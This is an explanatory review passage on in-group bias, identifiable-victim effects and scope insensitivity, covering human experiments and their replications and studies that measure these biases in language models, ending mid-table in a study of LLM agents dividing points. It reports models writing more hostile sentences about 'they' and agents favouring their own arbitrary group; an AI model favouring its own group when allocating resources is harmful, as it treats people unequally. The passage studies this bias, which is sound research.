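# In-group bias, identifiable-victim effects and insensitivity to numbers in large language models

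## The three human tendencies and what it means to test a model for them

People tend to treat members of their own group better than outsiders, to give more to one named victim than to many anonymous ones, and to respond only weakly to how many lives are at stake. Psychologists and economists have studied these tendencies for more than half a century, usually by giving people small sums of money or imaginary budgets and recording how they divide them. Researchers have recently run versions of the same experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to predict text from large amounts of human writing. To interpret a model's answers, we need to know what the human experiments measured and how well their results have held up, because some have held up less well than their fame suggests.

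### Favouring one's own group

In-group bias is treating or describing members of one's own group better than others because of the group membership itself. With real groups, it is hard to show that membership is the cause. Someone who favours neighbours over strangers may be returning past help or expecting help in future. Around 1970 Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, looked for a setting without any such history. He and his colleagues planned to start with groups that meant so little that nobody would discriminate between them, then add features one at a time until somebody did.

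In a minimal-group experiment, psychologists sort people into meaningless groups and have them divide points between members of each. *Minimal Group Effect*, by FORRT, an organisation of researchers that keeps records of replications, describes the procedure. Boys aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots appeared on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and then learned in private which group they belonged to. According to Neeson's revision notes, *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*, the painting version used 48 boys from one Bristol school, and the experimenters actually assigned them to groups at random. Each boy then divided rewards between other boys, whom he knew only by their group. Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, found that even these groups were enough for the boys to favour their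 own when giving out real rewards and penalties. In a second series, the gap between the groups influenced the boys' choices most, even when widening it left their own group with less. For example, a boy might give his group 7 points and the other group 1 when he could have given them 12 and 11.

The boys in Tajfel's experiments gave up nothing of their own, since the points went to others whatever they chose. Parochial altruism, by contrast, means being willing to give something up for one's own group while being indifferent or hostile to outsiders. A test for it must give the person deciding something to lose, and must measure generosity towards insiders separately from indifference or hostility towards outsiders. A donor who gives four dollars to a local child and two to a foreign one has shown in-group bias at her own expense. She has not shown hostility, and she has not quite shown indifference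 either, since she also gave to the foreign child.

### One victim and many

The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to give more to a specific, described victim than to victims described only by statistics. When a toddler named Jessica McClure fell into a well in Texas in 1987, the public sent more than $700,000. The economist Thomas Schelling had remarked two decades earlier that the death of a particular person stirs feelings that a statistical death does not.

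The best-known demonstration of the identifiable-victim effect is in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). Experimenters paid 159 people on a Pennsylvania campus five one-dollar bills each to fill in a survey about technology, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One version of the letter showed a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali facing severe hunger. Another gave statistics, including that food shortages affected more than three million children in Malawi. The third combined the two. People who read only about Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and people who read only the statistics gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story removed most of the increase in donations.

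The two letters differ in more than identification. One has a face, an age and a story, while the other describes a problem so large that five dollars may look pointless. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) had already tried to remove these other differences. In its laboratory game, some students kept a $10 stake and could share it with students who had lost theirs. Only the timing varied, with givers drawing the loser's number either before or after deciding how much to give. Givers handed over $3.42 when they had already drawn the number and $2.12 when they had not, though they learned nothing about the person from it. In the field version, 234 people in Pittsburgh read an appeal to build a house for a needy family. Gifts averaged $2.93 when the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 when it had yet to choose, a difference that only just reached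 the usual threshold of statistical significance. Both experiments tested a much weaker form of identification than Rokia's letter, and they suggest that having a recipient already determined accounts for part of the effect.

Small and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reflection removes the inconsistency. In another of their experiments, half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Participants who didn't read the lesson gave an average of $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 to the statistical victims, while those who did gave $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson made people consistent by reducing what they gave to Rokia, and gifts to the statistical victims hardly changed. Doing arithmetic before the appeal, rather than answering questions about feelings, also lowered gifts to Rokia without changing gifts to the statistical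 victims.

Whether identification also helps a group was the question of Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*. They asked 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem how much they would contribute towards a life-saving drug, either for one sick child or for eight. The drug cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in both cases, and it would save either everyone or no one. The amount of identifying detail varied in four steps. The average answers, in shekels, were these:

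| What the students learned | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the victims were sick children | 47.17 | 44.11 |
| Age | 26.45 | 46.97 |
| Age and name | 73.19 | 44.74 |
| Age, name and picture | 83.90 | 43.48 |

Detail raised the sums for a single child but not for eight. This is the singularity effect, in which identification raises giving to a single victim but raises giving to a group much less or not at all. The left-hand column is noisy, though. Only the version with a picture differed reliably from the version with no detail, and nobody predicted the dip when students learned the child's age. The preference for the single child persisted in a later experiment with real money, where 78 students, each paid ten shekels, gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one pictured child and 3.22 to the pictured group of eight. They also reported more distress over the single child,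 and the more distressed students tended to give more.

The effect depends on how the question is asked. Each of these students saw only one version, a design psychologists call separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, a person judges the options side by side. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, compared the two and found a preference for the single child in separate evaluation. People who saw both cases gave similar amounts to each, and less overall. The effect may also depend on who is answering. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, compared Bedouin and Western Israelis and found that people with more collectivist values were more likely to give similar amounts to one child and to a group.

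### Numbers of lives

Scope insensitivity is valuing a benefit or harm in a way that barely changes with the number of individuals affected. In the standard example, from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked separate groups of people what they would pay to keep 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The averages usually quoted are $80, $78 and $88, respectively. Kogut and Ritov's top row shows the same pattern, with 47 shekels for one unidentified child and 44 for eight. *Scope insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2014) treats the pattern as a limit on how well intuition can value human lives in public policy.

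One explanation for this is psychophysical numbing, the tendency to value each life less as the number of lives at risk grows. The idea comes from the study of the senses, where a candle that is obvious in a dark room is invisible in a floodlit one. Psychologists model such judgments with a power function, ψ = kφ^β, where φ is the size of the stimulus, ψ is how large it seems, and k is a constant. When the exponent β is below 1, each further unit adds less than the one before. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) cite a study of how people perceive deaths in war that estimated β at 0.32. By that formula, a war with nine times the dead seems only about twice as bad. (The paper says "three times", which would need an exponent of 0.5.) When the same deaths were presented as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, which implies almost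 no numbing.

Their own experiments held the number of lives saved constant and varied the size of the group those people came from. In the first, 54 students judged aid programmes for Rwandan refugees that would each supply enough clean water to save 4,500 people from cholera. One programme served a camp of 11,000 and the other a camp of 250,000. Nearly all the students understood that both would save the same number. When asked directly where it was better to save them, about 44% chose the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger. In the second experiment, 162 students considered a water-purifying aircraft that could keep about 1,500 people alive a day wherever it went. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and would have sent the aircraft to small camps in 93% of cases and to large ones in 59%.

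A student who prefers to help the small camp may be numb to the larger number of people, or may be following a simpler rule. Under that rule, called proportion dominance, people judge a rescue by the share of those at risk who are saved rather than by the number saved, and 4,500 is a far larger share of 11,000 than of 250,000. Most of the camp results fit either explanation, but one does not. In some scenarios the aircraft would raise the share of a large camp's water needs that were met from 5% to 7%, and in others from 93% to 95%. The gain in share is the same, yet across both camp sizes students rated help higher when it brought a camp close to meeting all its needs (5.73) than when it started from almost nothing (5.27). A strict share rule cannot produce that difference, but a value curve that is steepest close to zero deaths can.

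In the third experiment, students' answers depended on how the question was asked. Students said how many lives a new treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million, for diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 or 290,000 people a year. About 65% required more lives saved for the bigger diseases, and their median answers were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, with a median of 100. But when the same students saw three treatments together, with the number of lives each would save, a majority ranked them by that number and only about 16% by the share of the disease's victims saved.

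Proportion is also relevant to Rokia's case, because a single identified victim is a group of one and saving her saves the whole group. In 1997 Jenni and Loewenstein compared four possible causes of the identifiable-victim effect and concluded that this high proportion was the most important. The identifiable-victim effect is still distinct from the effect of proportion, since gifts in Small and Loewenstein's game differed between the two conditions even though the proportion was the same.

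### How secure the human findings are

Two measures of effect size recur in this literature, Cohen's d and the odds ratio. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 large. In Kogut and Ritov's table, the gap between the pictured child and the unidentified one is about 37 shekels and the spread is roughly 65 to 70, so d is a little over 0.5. For the groups of eight, d is practically zero. The odds ratio, which suits yes-or-no outcomes, is the odds of an outcome in one condition divided by its odds in another, so 1 means no difference. In Small and Loewenstein's field experiment, 69.5% of people gave something when the charity had already chosen the family, and 56.9% when it had not. The odds are 2.28 and 1.32, so the odds ratio is about 1.7. The percentages themselves differ by a factor of only 1.2, so reading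 the odds ratio as "1.7 times as likely to give" would overstate the effect.

A single experiment can find an identifiable-victim effect of d = 0.5 even though the average across many experiments is much smaller. Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), a single-author preprint on the effect in language models, reports their result as d = 0.10 for a single identified victim and close to zero for identified groups. This difference is in the direction the singularity effect predicts, but d = 0.10 is only half the conventional value for a small effect, d = 0.2.

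Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the Rokia study with a large sample and a preregistered plan, meaning that they fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They found no identifiable-victim effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in its atlas of replications, records the replication as failed and gives the share of variation in donations that identification explained as .000, with a 95% confidence interval from .000 to .003. The corresponding figure in Small and colleagues' experiment with the three letters was .07, more than twenty times the top of that interval. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier literature and found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and not null ones. The replication's donations were hypothetical, whereas the campus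 donors gave real money, and this may account for some of the gap. However, Kogut and Ritov found their effect with imagined money as well as real, which weakens that explanation.

FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* lists one replication of their study, by Majumder and colleagues in 2024, and classes it as failed. About 1,800 Americans imagined having five dollars to give towards saving either one sick child or eight, with or without names and pictures. Neither the number of children nor their identification detectably changed how much people would give, and the two did not interact. The five-dollar limit is a weakness, because many participants gave the maximum and could not go higher. Even so, the sample was sixteen times as large as the original, so the replication should have detected an effect of the original size.

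Majumder and colleagues also varied the nationality of the identified children, who were American, like the participants, in some versions and Russian in others. Participants offered less to the Russians (d = 0.24). So the same people, in the same task, favoured their own nation, gave about as much for one child as for eight, and did not favour an identified victim. This suggests that the three tendencies are separable. An official who weighs every nationality equally may still feel that saving 4,500 lives matters less in a camp of 250,000 than in a smaller one, and a partisan may be fully sensitive to numbers but count only people on his own side.

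Separable tendencies can still influence each other. In *How far is the suffering?*, Kogut, Ritov and colleagues (2018) told Israeli students that a sick child lived in their neighbourhood, their town or their country. Greater distance lowered the sums offered for an unidentified child but made no difference for a child with a name and a picture. The researchers used a one-sided test for this interaction, which makes significance easier to reach, and they describe earlier work comparing insiders with outsiders as mixed. An experiment with a named victim whose name also signals a nationality therefore tests identifiability and group membership at once.

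This record changes how to interpret a model's score. A model that gives the same amount to Rokia as to victims described by statistics may not differ from people, since the largest recent human studies also found no difference. An effect of d = 0.5 in a model would be stronger than the pooled human evidence supports, even if it closely matched a famous experiment from 2005.

### What a test on a language model measures

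Researchers also need to specify which version of a model they are testing and whether it has been given a persona. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training to follow instructions or suit human raters. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions as if completing an exam paper. Post-training is all the later training, such as instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good responses), learning from human preferences, and reinforcement learning for reasoning. Some companies release both versions. Raiyan's experiments, for instance, include two sizes of Meta's LLaMA 3, each as a base model and as an instruction-tuned one. Comparing the two versions is the closest available substitute for testing a model before and after alignment training, though they can differ in other ways too. A prompt can also give a model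 a persona, an identity to adopt such as a nationality or a party, and its answers may differ from those it gives without one.

Experiments on models measure three different things that are easy to confuse. Some measure what a model writes about groups. A researcher has it complete many sentences that begin with "We are" or "They are" and counts how many are warm or hostile. Others measure what the model chooses when it splits points between two groups or divides a budget between helping Rokia and relieving a famine. Others measure what it predicts about people, such as how much an average person would donate after reading a given letter, or how upset that person would feel.

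The same model can give different results on each kind of measurement. For example, a model might predict that people will give Rokia twice as much as the statistical victims, but divide its own budget evenly. The prediction reproduces the result of a well-known paper, perhaps because the paper was in the training text. It shows that the model can predict the bias in people, not that the model has the bias itself. A model can also write even-handedly about every group but split points unequally between them. A bias is masked when training suppresses it under some ways of asking, but the disposition remains and appears under others. Detecting masking takes at least two kinds of measurement on the same model.

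The boundaries are least clear for base models and personas. A base model only continues text, so its "choice" of a donation is also an estimate of how such a document would continue. Similarly, when a model is told to answer as a French voter, its allocation may be a preference that the persona brought out or a prediction of what French voters do. If an experiment reports only the allocation, readers cannot tell which it is.

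Two features of the human experiments need care when applied to a model. First, Small and colleagues' participants saw one letter each, and those who had first read about the effect behaved differently. A model that sees both letters in one conversation is doing joint evaluation, and a model whose training text included the psychology literature may already have been exposed to descriptions of the effect. Second, Cohen's d divides an effect by the spread of answers. For people, that spread comes from differences between individuals, and it was about two dollars in the Rokia experiments. For a single model, it comes from repeated runs of the same system, which may give nearly the same answer every time. A shift of 50 cents is a d of 0.25 when the spread is two dollars and a d of 1 when it is 50 cents, so a model can show a larger d than people do even when its donations shift by less money.

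## In-group bias in the sentences models write about "we" and "they"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had dozens of models complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are" many times, then compared the tone of the results. They call it in-group solidarity when the "we" sentences are more often positive, and out-group hostility when the "they" sentences are more often negative. All the models date from early 2024 or before, so the scores describe an earlier generation than the models now in use.

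### From two words to an odds ratio

The researchers let each model continue for up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), with some randomness so that the same two words led to many different sentences. They discarded very short sentences and any that shared a run of five words with another, and kept generating until each model had 1,000 usable sentences of each kind. This filtering removed more than half of most models' output. It removed more "we" sentences than "they" sentences, which suggests that the models repeated themselves more after "We are".

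A second program then labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. This was a version of RoBERTa, a smaller language model, that other researchers had trained to judge the tone of tweets. The last step was a logistic regression for each model, which estimates how the odds of a positive label depend on the opening words:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁ · Ingroup + β₂ · TTR + β₃ · Length

p is the probability that a sentence is positive, and Ingroup is 1 for a "we" sentence and 0 for a "they" sentence. TTR is the number of different words in the sentence divided by its total number of words. TTR and Length adjust for repetitive or long sentences. Raising e to the power β₁ gives the odds ratio for in-group solidarity. A second regression of the same form, for negative labels and with an indicator for "they" sentences, gives the odds ratio for out-group hostility. Because the researchers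 ran 112 of these tests, they required a p-value below 0.0004 instead of the usual 0.05.

If 40% of a model's "they" sentences are positive, the odds of a positive sentence are 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.93 raises the odds to 1.29 for "we" sentences, which is a probability of 1.29 / 2.29, or about 56%. In this example, "we" sentences are 1.4 times as likely to be positive as "they" sentences.

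### The scores

Pooled over 56 models and 112,000 sentences, the odds ratio was 1.93 for in-group solidarity (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 1.98) and 2.15 for out-group hostility (2.08 to 2.23). All but four of the models showed significant solidarity, and all but six showed significant hostility.

Hu and colleagues write that "we" sentences were 93% "more likely" to be positive and "they" sentences 115% "more likely" to be negative, but these percentages refer to odds. The raw shares in their supplement show the size of the effect more clearly. Across all 56 models, 47.6% of "we" sentences and 31.8% of "they" sentences were positive, while 11.8% of "we" sentences and 22.0% of "they" sentences were negative. A "we" sentence was therefore about 50% more likely to be positive, and a "they" sentence about 86% more likely to be negative. "They" sentences were still positive more often than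 negative, and nearly half were neutral. "Hostility" here means only that negative sentences were more common after "They are" than after "We are".

The hostility score can also mislead when it is used to rank models. Meta's LLaMA-13B has one of the highest scores in the study, 7.90, because only 2% of its "we" sentences were negative. Its share of negative "they" sentences was 14%, well below the average. OPT-IML-30B, another Meta model, wrote negative "they" sentences 38% of the time, more than any other model, but scored 2.57 because 20% of its "we" sentences were negative too. The share of negative "they" sentences is therefore a better guide than the odds ratio to how often a model insults outsiders.

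To compare the models with people, the researchers took sentences with the same two openings from four large collections of web text used to train models, and put them through the same filter, classifier and regression. The pooled odds ratios were 1.68 for solidarity and 1.69 for hostility. Across the individual collections, they ranged from 1.36 to 1.97 for solidarity and from 1.43 to 2.21 for hostility.

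The researchers conclude that models show these biases to about the same degree as people. Of the 56 models they tested, 44 did not differ significantly from the web text in solidarity, and 42 did not differ significantly in hostility. But each model contributed only 2,000 sentences, and a test of that size can easily miss a moderate difference. When the researchers pooled all the models and all the web text, both biases were reliably larger in the models. The models' odds ratios were about 1.9 for solidarity and 2.1 for hostility, compared with about 1.6 for each in the web text.

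Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) published the final version under the same title in *Nature Computational Science*. It refers to 77 models instead of 56, but its main scores are identical because they come from the same 56 models, which could continue the bare words "We are" or "They are". The hostility figure for web text changed from 1.69 to 1.70. The remaining models were mostly chatbots, which cannot do the task in that form. GPT-4, for instance, typically replied that the message looked incomplete. The researchers gave these models a longer prompt, consisting of a random sentence from the web and an instruction to write a sentence starting with one of the two phrases.

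Scores under the longer prompt were mostly lower, and GPT-4 showed no gap, with odds ratios of 1.04 and 1.00. Chatbots have had more post-training than most of the other models, but the prompt also affects the scores. Gemma-7B-IT, a small Google model that could handle both prompts, had a hostility score of 8.66 with the bare words and 1.27 with the longer prompt. The solidarity score of text-bison, another Google model, rose from 0.96 to 1.54 with the longer prompt. A single score therefore cannot be treated as a fixed trait of the model.

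### Sentences from real conversations

The researchers also looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, in two public collections of conversations. WildChat has over half a million exchanges between users and ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million exchanges involving 25 models. The researchers extracted every sentence that began with "We are" or "They are", whether a user or a model had written it. Models wrote about four-fifths of the 25,395 sentences. The table compares the preprint's reported results with the laboratory scores.

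| Who wrote the sentences | In-group solidarity | Out-group hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models, bare prompt | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Web text, four collections | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| ChatGPT in WildChat | 1.71 | 1.40 |
| Users in WildChat | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| Models in LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Users in LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1.55 | 3.08 |

In the journal version, which pools the two collections, models and users were about equally warm towards "we" (1.80 for models and 1.86 for users), but users were harsher about "they" (2.58, compared with 1.57 for models).

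ChatGPT's scores in WildChat are hard to reconcile with GPT-4's in the laboratory, even allowing for the fact that WildChat also includes the older GPT-3.5. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training may become less effective over a long conversation, or that biased messages from users may influence the replies. A simpler possible explanation is that users choose the subject in a conversation, whereas the laboratory's random context sentences spread the subjects evenly over "we" and "they". Asking for a company's "About us" page will produce cheerful "we" sentences, and asking for a description of a villain's henchmen will produce unpleasant "they" sentences. The WildChat scores could therefore reflect a bias in the model, a difference in what people ask it to write, or both.

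### The same test in Mandarin

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, repeated the test in Mandarin on five base models and five instruction-tuned models, all from Chinese companies. Some, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, are newer than any model in the English study. They used eight pairs of openings, including "We believe" and "Our way is", and labelled the sentiment of each sentence by majority vote of three classifiers. These labels matched their own hand labels on 83.5% of a set of 200 sentences.

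Nearly all the models were biased in the same direction as the English ones, but often only slightly, with many odds ratios between 1.0 and 1.2. If 40% of "they" sentences are positive, an odds ratio of 1.2 means that about 44% of "we" sentences are. That is a gap of four percentage points, compared with the sixteen implied by the English average. The larger effects were mostly in the base models, where they came more from negative sentences about "they" than from positive ones about "we".

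Liu and colleagues also scored each sentence for toxicity, using a tool that rates from 0 to 1 how likely a comment is to make people leave a discussion. "They" sentences scored higher than "we" sentences for nearly every model, typically by 0.01 to 0.04. Those differences would be too small to notice for someone reading a few sentences.

Their results for real conversations in Chinese only partly match those in English. In the Chinese-language part of WildChat, ChatGPT's sentences showed both solidarity and hostility, but the users' sentences showed neither to a significant degree. In English, users were more hostile than ChatGPT. The Chinese sample includes only 493 sentences by users, too few to detect a modest bias, and about 85% of all its sentences come from conversations with GPT-3.5. The researchers call this part of their work exploratory.

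### What a warm sentence about "we" measures

*Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary on the English study, makes a stronger claim in its title than the models' sentences can support. In-group bias requires a group of one's own, and the prompt "We are" does not specify which group "we" refers to. A base model given those words continues the kind of text in which they tend to appear.

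Much of the text that begins with "We are" is self-promotion by companies, charities and sports clubs. By contrast, "They are" is a natural way to begin a complaint about a landlord or an airline. "They" can also refer to things, such as shoes or tax forms. A model that had learned only which kinds of writing start with which words would produce positive "we" sentences and more negative "they" sentences, even if it favored no group.

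GPT-4's behaviour fits this account well. When Hu and colleagues simply asked it to help finish a sentence beginning "we are", five of the ten completions they list were about being ready for a challenge and three were offers of assistance, much like the language of mission statements and help desks. A sentence can also be negative in tone without being disloyal to the group. One model continued "We are" with an apology to a customer for an inconvenience, and the classifier labelled it negative, so the apology counted against in-group solidarity.

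The human baseline does not show whether the gap reflects in-group bias or the kinds of writing in which "we" and "they" appear. The web text includes the same company pages and complaints, so if the gap reflects kinds of writing, people's sentences will show it too.

The researchers tried ten other ways of classifying sentiment and got broadly similar results, so the gap is unlikely to depend on the choice of classifier. But classifying a sentence as positive doesn't explain why it is positive. Other openings, such as "We often" and "They often", also gave similar results, but the researchers tested these on models they had trained further on partisan tweets, which are unusually hostile.

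The most relevant check on this objection was a control for topic. The researchers used a computer to sort the sentences of 51 models into 60 topics and found that "we" and "they" sentences differed in topic. When they added topic to the regressions, solidarity remained in 44 of the 51 models, with an average odds ratio of about 2, and hostility in 37, with an average of about 2.34. Some scores fell considerably, such as Llama 2-7B's hostility score, which went from 3.87 to 2.36. So topic differences, such as "we" sentences being about teamwork and "they" sentences being about crime, don't fully explain the gap. But controlling for topic doesn't control for the writer's purpose. A hotel's website and a guest's angry review of the hotel are on the same topic, but the hotel calls itself "we" and the guest calls it "they".

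As a control, the researchers gave the smallest version of GPT-2 openings that named a group, such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are", and did the same for men, Republicans, Democrats and Cambridge students. Both openings in each pair name the same group and differ only in whether the writer belongs to it. The odds ratios were similar to those for "we" and "they" without a named group. This makes company self-descriptions a much less likely explanation, though the evidence comes from one small model released in 2019.

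Liu and colleagues ran a much larger version of this control with 240 groups, from Shanghainese to Buddhists to people with hepatitis B, and reported the sentiment results for the base version of Qwen3-8B. For gender, race and nationality, the odds ratios were typically above 1.4. For ethnicity and level of education, they were close to 1 or below it, so the model wrote about as warmly from outside the group as from inside. A general preference for "we" would not predict such differences. The researchers suggest that uneven safety training may be responsible, but that does not easily explain differences in a base model, which has had no such training. I think the differences more likely come from how people write about each kind of group, though the experiment did not test this.

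The English "they" can refer to things such as shoes and tax forms, but written Mandarin has a separate word for things. Without that ambiguity, the gap between "we" and "they" sentences is smaller but persists. Written Mandarin also has a "they" for groups of women only, and in several models sentences with this form were more toxic than those with the general one. Both forms place the writer outside the group, so this difference must come from attitudes to gender or from the contexts in which people use the feminine form.

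None of these checks separates favouring a group from presenting oneself well. A person who writes "As nurses, we are dedicated" is praising both her group and herself. Comparing "I am" with "She is" could help separate the two. If those openings produced an equally large gap, most of the effect would be ordinary self-presentation, not something specific to groups. The checks that Hu and colleagues describe do not include this comparison. They acknowledge that their measure simplifies a complex phenomenon and is not meant for judging individual sentences.

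*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in two sizes of GPT-2, in Llama-2 7B and in Llama-3 8B, a model the original study did not include. To locate the source of the gap inside the models, it uses edge attribution patching, which estimates how much each connection between a model's components contributes to a given behaviour. A small share of the connections, mainly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the gap. The connections behind the "we" sentences overlapped only partly with those behind the "they" sentences.

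Intervening on the top-ranked connections reduced the gap more than intervening on an equal number chosen at random. It also made the models substantially worse at judging grammar, choosing sensible endings for short passages and predicting ordinary text. The result does not show whether the gap came largely from general knowledge of how people use "we" and "they" or from a real preference for one's own group. The damage would be expected if the gap came from general knowledge, but also if it came from a preference that relied on the same connections.

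## Favouritism between arbitrary groups when models divide points

Asking a model to divide points tests in-group bias more directly than counting warm sentences, because the prompt assigns the model to a group and the answer shows who gains. In a minimal-group experiment, researchers tell the model it belongs to one of two groups with meaningless names and ask it to allocate points between one recipient from each group. Most of these experiments use "agents", which are copies of a language model that each have a name, a group and sometimes a record of earlier rounds. The results depend heavily on whether an agent could have kept the points for itself and on what it has seen the groups do before.

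### Early experiments

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, followed Tajfel's design closely. They divided 64 agents into two groups and had each agent choose one column from a table with two rows and thirteen columns. Each column set the payoffs for two recipients, and moving along the table raised one payoff and lowered the other. Agents chose columns near the middle when both recipients came from the same group. When the recipients came from different groups, the choices shifted towards the agent's own group, but this shift disappeared if the researchers described the other group as human. The shift was significant in three versions of the table, which differed in how much the other group lost for each point the agent's group gained. Because every gain for one group was a loss for the other, it is impossible to tell from this task whether an agent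 was helping its own group or hurting the other one.

In that task the agents had nothing of their own to lose. Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, used dictator games, in which one player alone decides what both players get. Eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral chose between pairs of payoffs, such as 400 points each, or 600 for the model and 200 for the other player. The prompt also put both players into groups, according to a colour drawn from an envelope, a preference between two painters, a hometown or a school. The researchers then estimated how much weight the models gave to four motives, and whether the weights changed when the players shared a group:

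choice = β₀ + Σ βₖ · motiveₖ + Σ γₖ · (same group × motiveₖ) + error

The choice equals 1 for the first option and −1 for the second. The motives are the model's own payoff, its lead over the other player, equality, and the total payoff. Each equals 1 if it favours the first option, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it favours neither. In the example, equality favours 400 each, the model's own payoff favours 600 and 200, and the total is the same either way. A positive γ for equality would mean the model gives equality more weight when the other player belongs to its own group. Leng and Yuan found group effects more often in higher-capacity models. However, hometowns and schools are meaningful to people, so this finding is only partly about arbitrary groups.

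*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a minimal-group experiment on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, with 160 attempts per condition. Without a persona, the model declined to divide the points in 10% to 24% of attempts, depending on the version of the task. With an agreeable or disagreeable persona, it declined in fewer than 5%. When it answered, it showed modest favouritism in some conditions, and less with the disagreeable persona. These averages are hard to interpret because refusals can bias them in either direction. They overstate favouritism if the model mostly refuses when it would otherwise have split the points evenly, and understate it if most refusals replace answers that would have favoured its own group.

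In the preprint *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, Lee (2026) ran simulations of 500 turns, each with 20 agents that were copies of one small open model, split evenly between groups named Kappa and Tilon. In each turn an agent met another at random and chose one of six actions towards it, such as complimenting, cooperating or criticising. Fixed rules converted the actions into trust scores between 0 and 1, which the agents saw in later turns. All six models Lee tested developed higher trust scores within groups than between them when the group labels were visible, by 0.014 to 0.100, but none did when the labels were hidden.

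Lee gives values of Cohen's d from 0.84 to 4.52 for these gaps, but warns against comparing them with the usual benchmarks, because these values measure how consistent the gap was between repeated runs. The actions are easier to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B complimented members of its own group about 12 percentage points more often than outsiders, and was neutral towards outsiders more often by about the same amount. No model criticised or gossiped more once it could see the labels. In the simulations with Falcon-3-10B, average trust within groups was 0.670 with or without visible labels, while trust between groups fell from 0.672 to 0.624 when labels were visible.

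The design of these simulations does not separate two reasons an agent may favour a Kappa: the label itself, or the fact that earlier Kappas complimented the agent and its trust scores reflect that. An agent also gives up nothing by complimenting another. When Lee limited how often agents could use the most valuable actions, the gap between groups did not grow in any model, contrary to the theory that scarcity intensifies conflict between groups.

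### Separating the label from the history

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), also a single-author preprint, separately varied the label, the history and how much the model gave up by giving. Chen cites Leng and Yuan and another preprint by Lee, *Toward a social psychology of AI* (2026), as evidence that an arbitrary label is enough for models to favour their own group in a single decision. Chen also claims that in every published study of this kind, the model gives up nothing of its own by giving. That is true of Wang and colleagues' tables, but in Leng and Yuan's games a model could give up its own points.

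Chen's main experiments use "societies" of eight agents, all copies of one model, split into two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. Chen reshuffles the names for every society so that they carry no meaning. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent's history is a log of the allocations it was involved in, showing who gave what to whom and which group each belonged to. After ten rounds, it has about thirty entries.

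Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions, with no memory of the previous ones. In some of them Chen withholds the log, and in some Chen hides the candidates' groups. The decisions also come in two versions. In the costless version the agent has to give away all ten points, and the prompt states that it will receive nothing either way. In the costly version it can keep as many as it likes. Chen measures three quantities:

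- Favouritism = points to the candidate from the agent's own group − points to the other candidate
- Label effect = favouritism with labels and no history − favouritism with neither
- History effect = favouritism with labels and history − favouritism with labels only

Suppose an agent has no log and gives each candidate 3 points when it cannot see their groups, but gives them 4 and 2 when it can. Its label effect is 2 points. If it gives them 8 and 1 when it can also read its log, its favouritism is 7 points and its history effect is 5.

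Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main experiments on three of Anthropic's Claude models. The study used about 4,400 societies and 3.3 million model calls. Agents in one society share a history, so each society counts as a single observation, and each condition has only four to eight societies. That is enough to detect the largest effects, which barely varied between societies, but not to rank models whose scores are close.

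### When giving is free and when it costs points

The table gives both effects for all eighteen models, in points out of ten.

| Model | Costless: label effect | Costless: history effect | Costly: label effect | Costly: history effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.55 | −1.26 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.22 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.72 | −0.24 | 1.53 | 0.73 |
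| GPT-4o | 3.80 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 2.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.62 | 2.38 | 2.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.91 | 3.11 | 3.10 | 5.20 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.62 | 1.08 | 1.91 | 3.46 |
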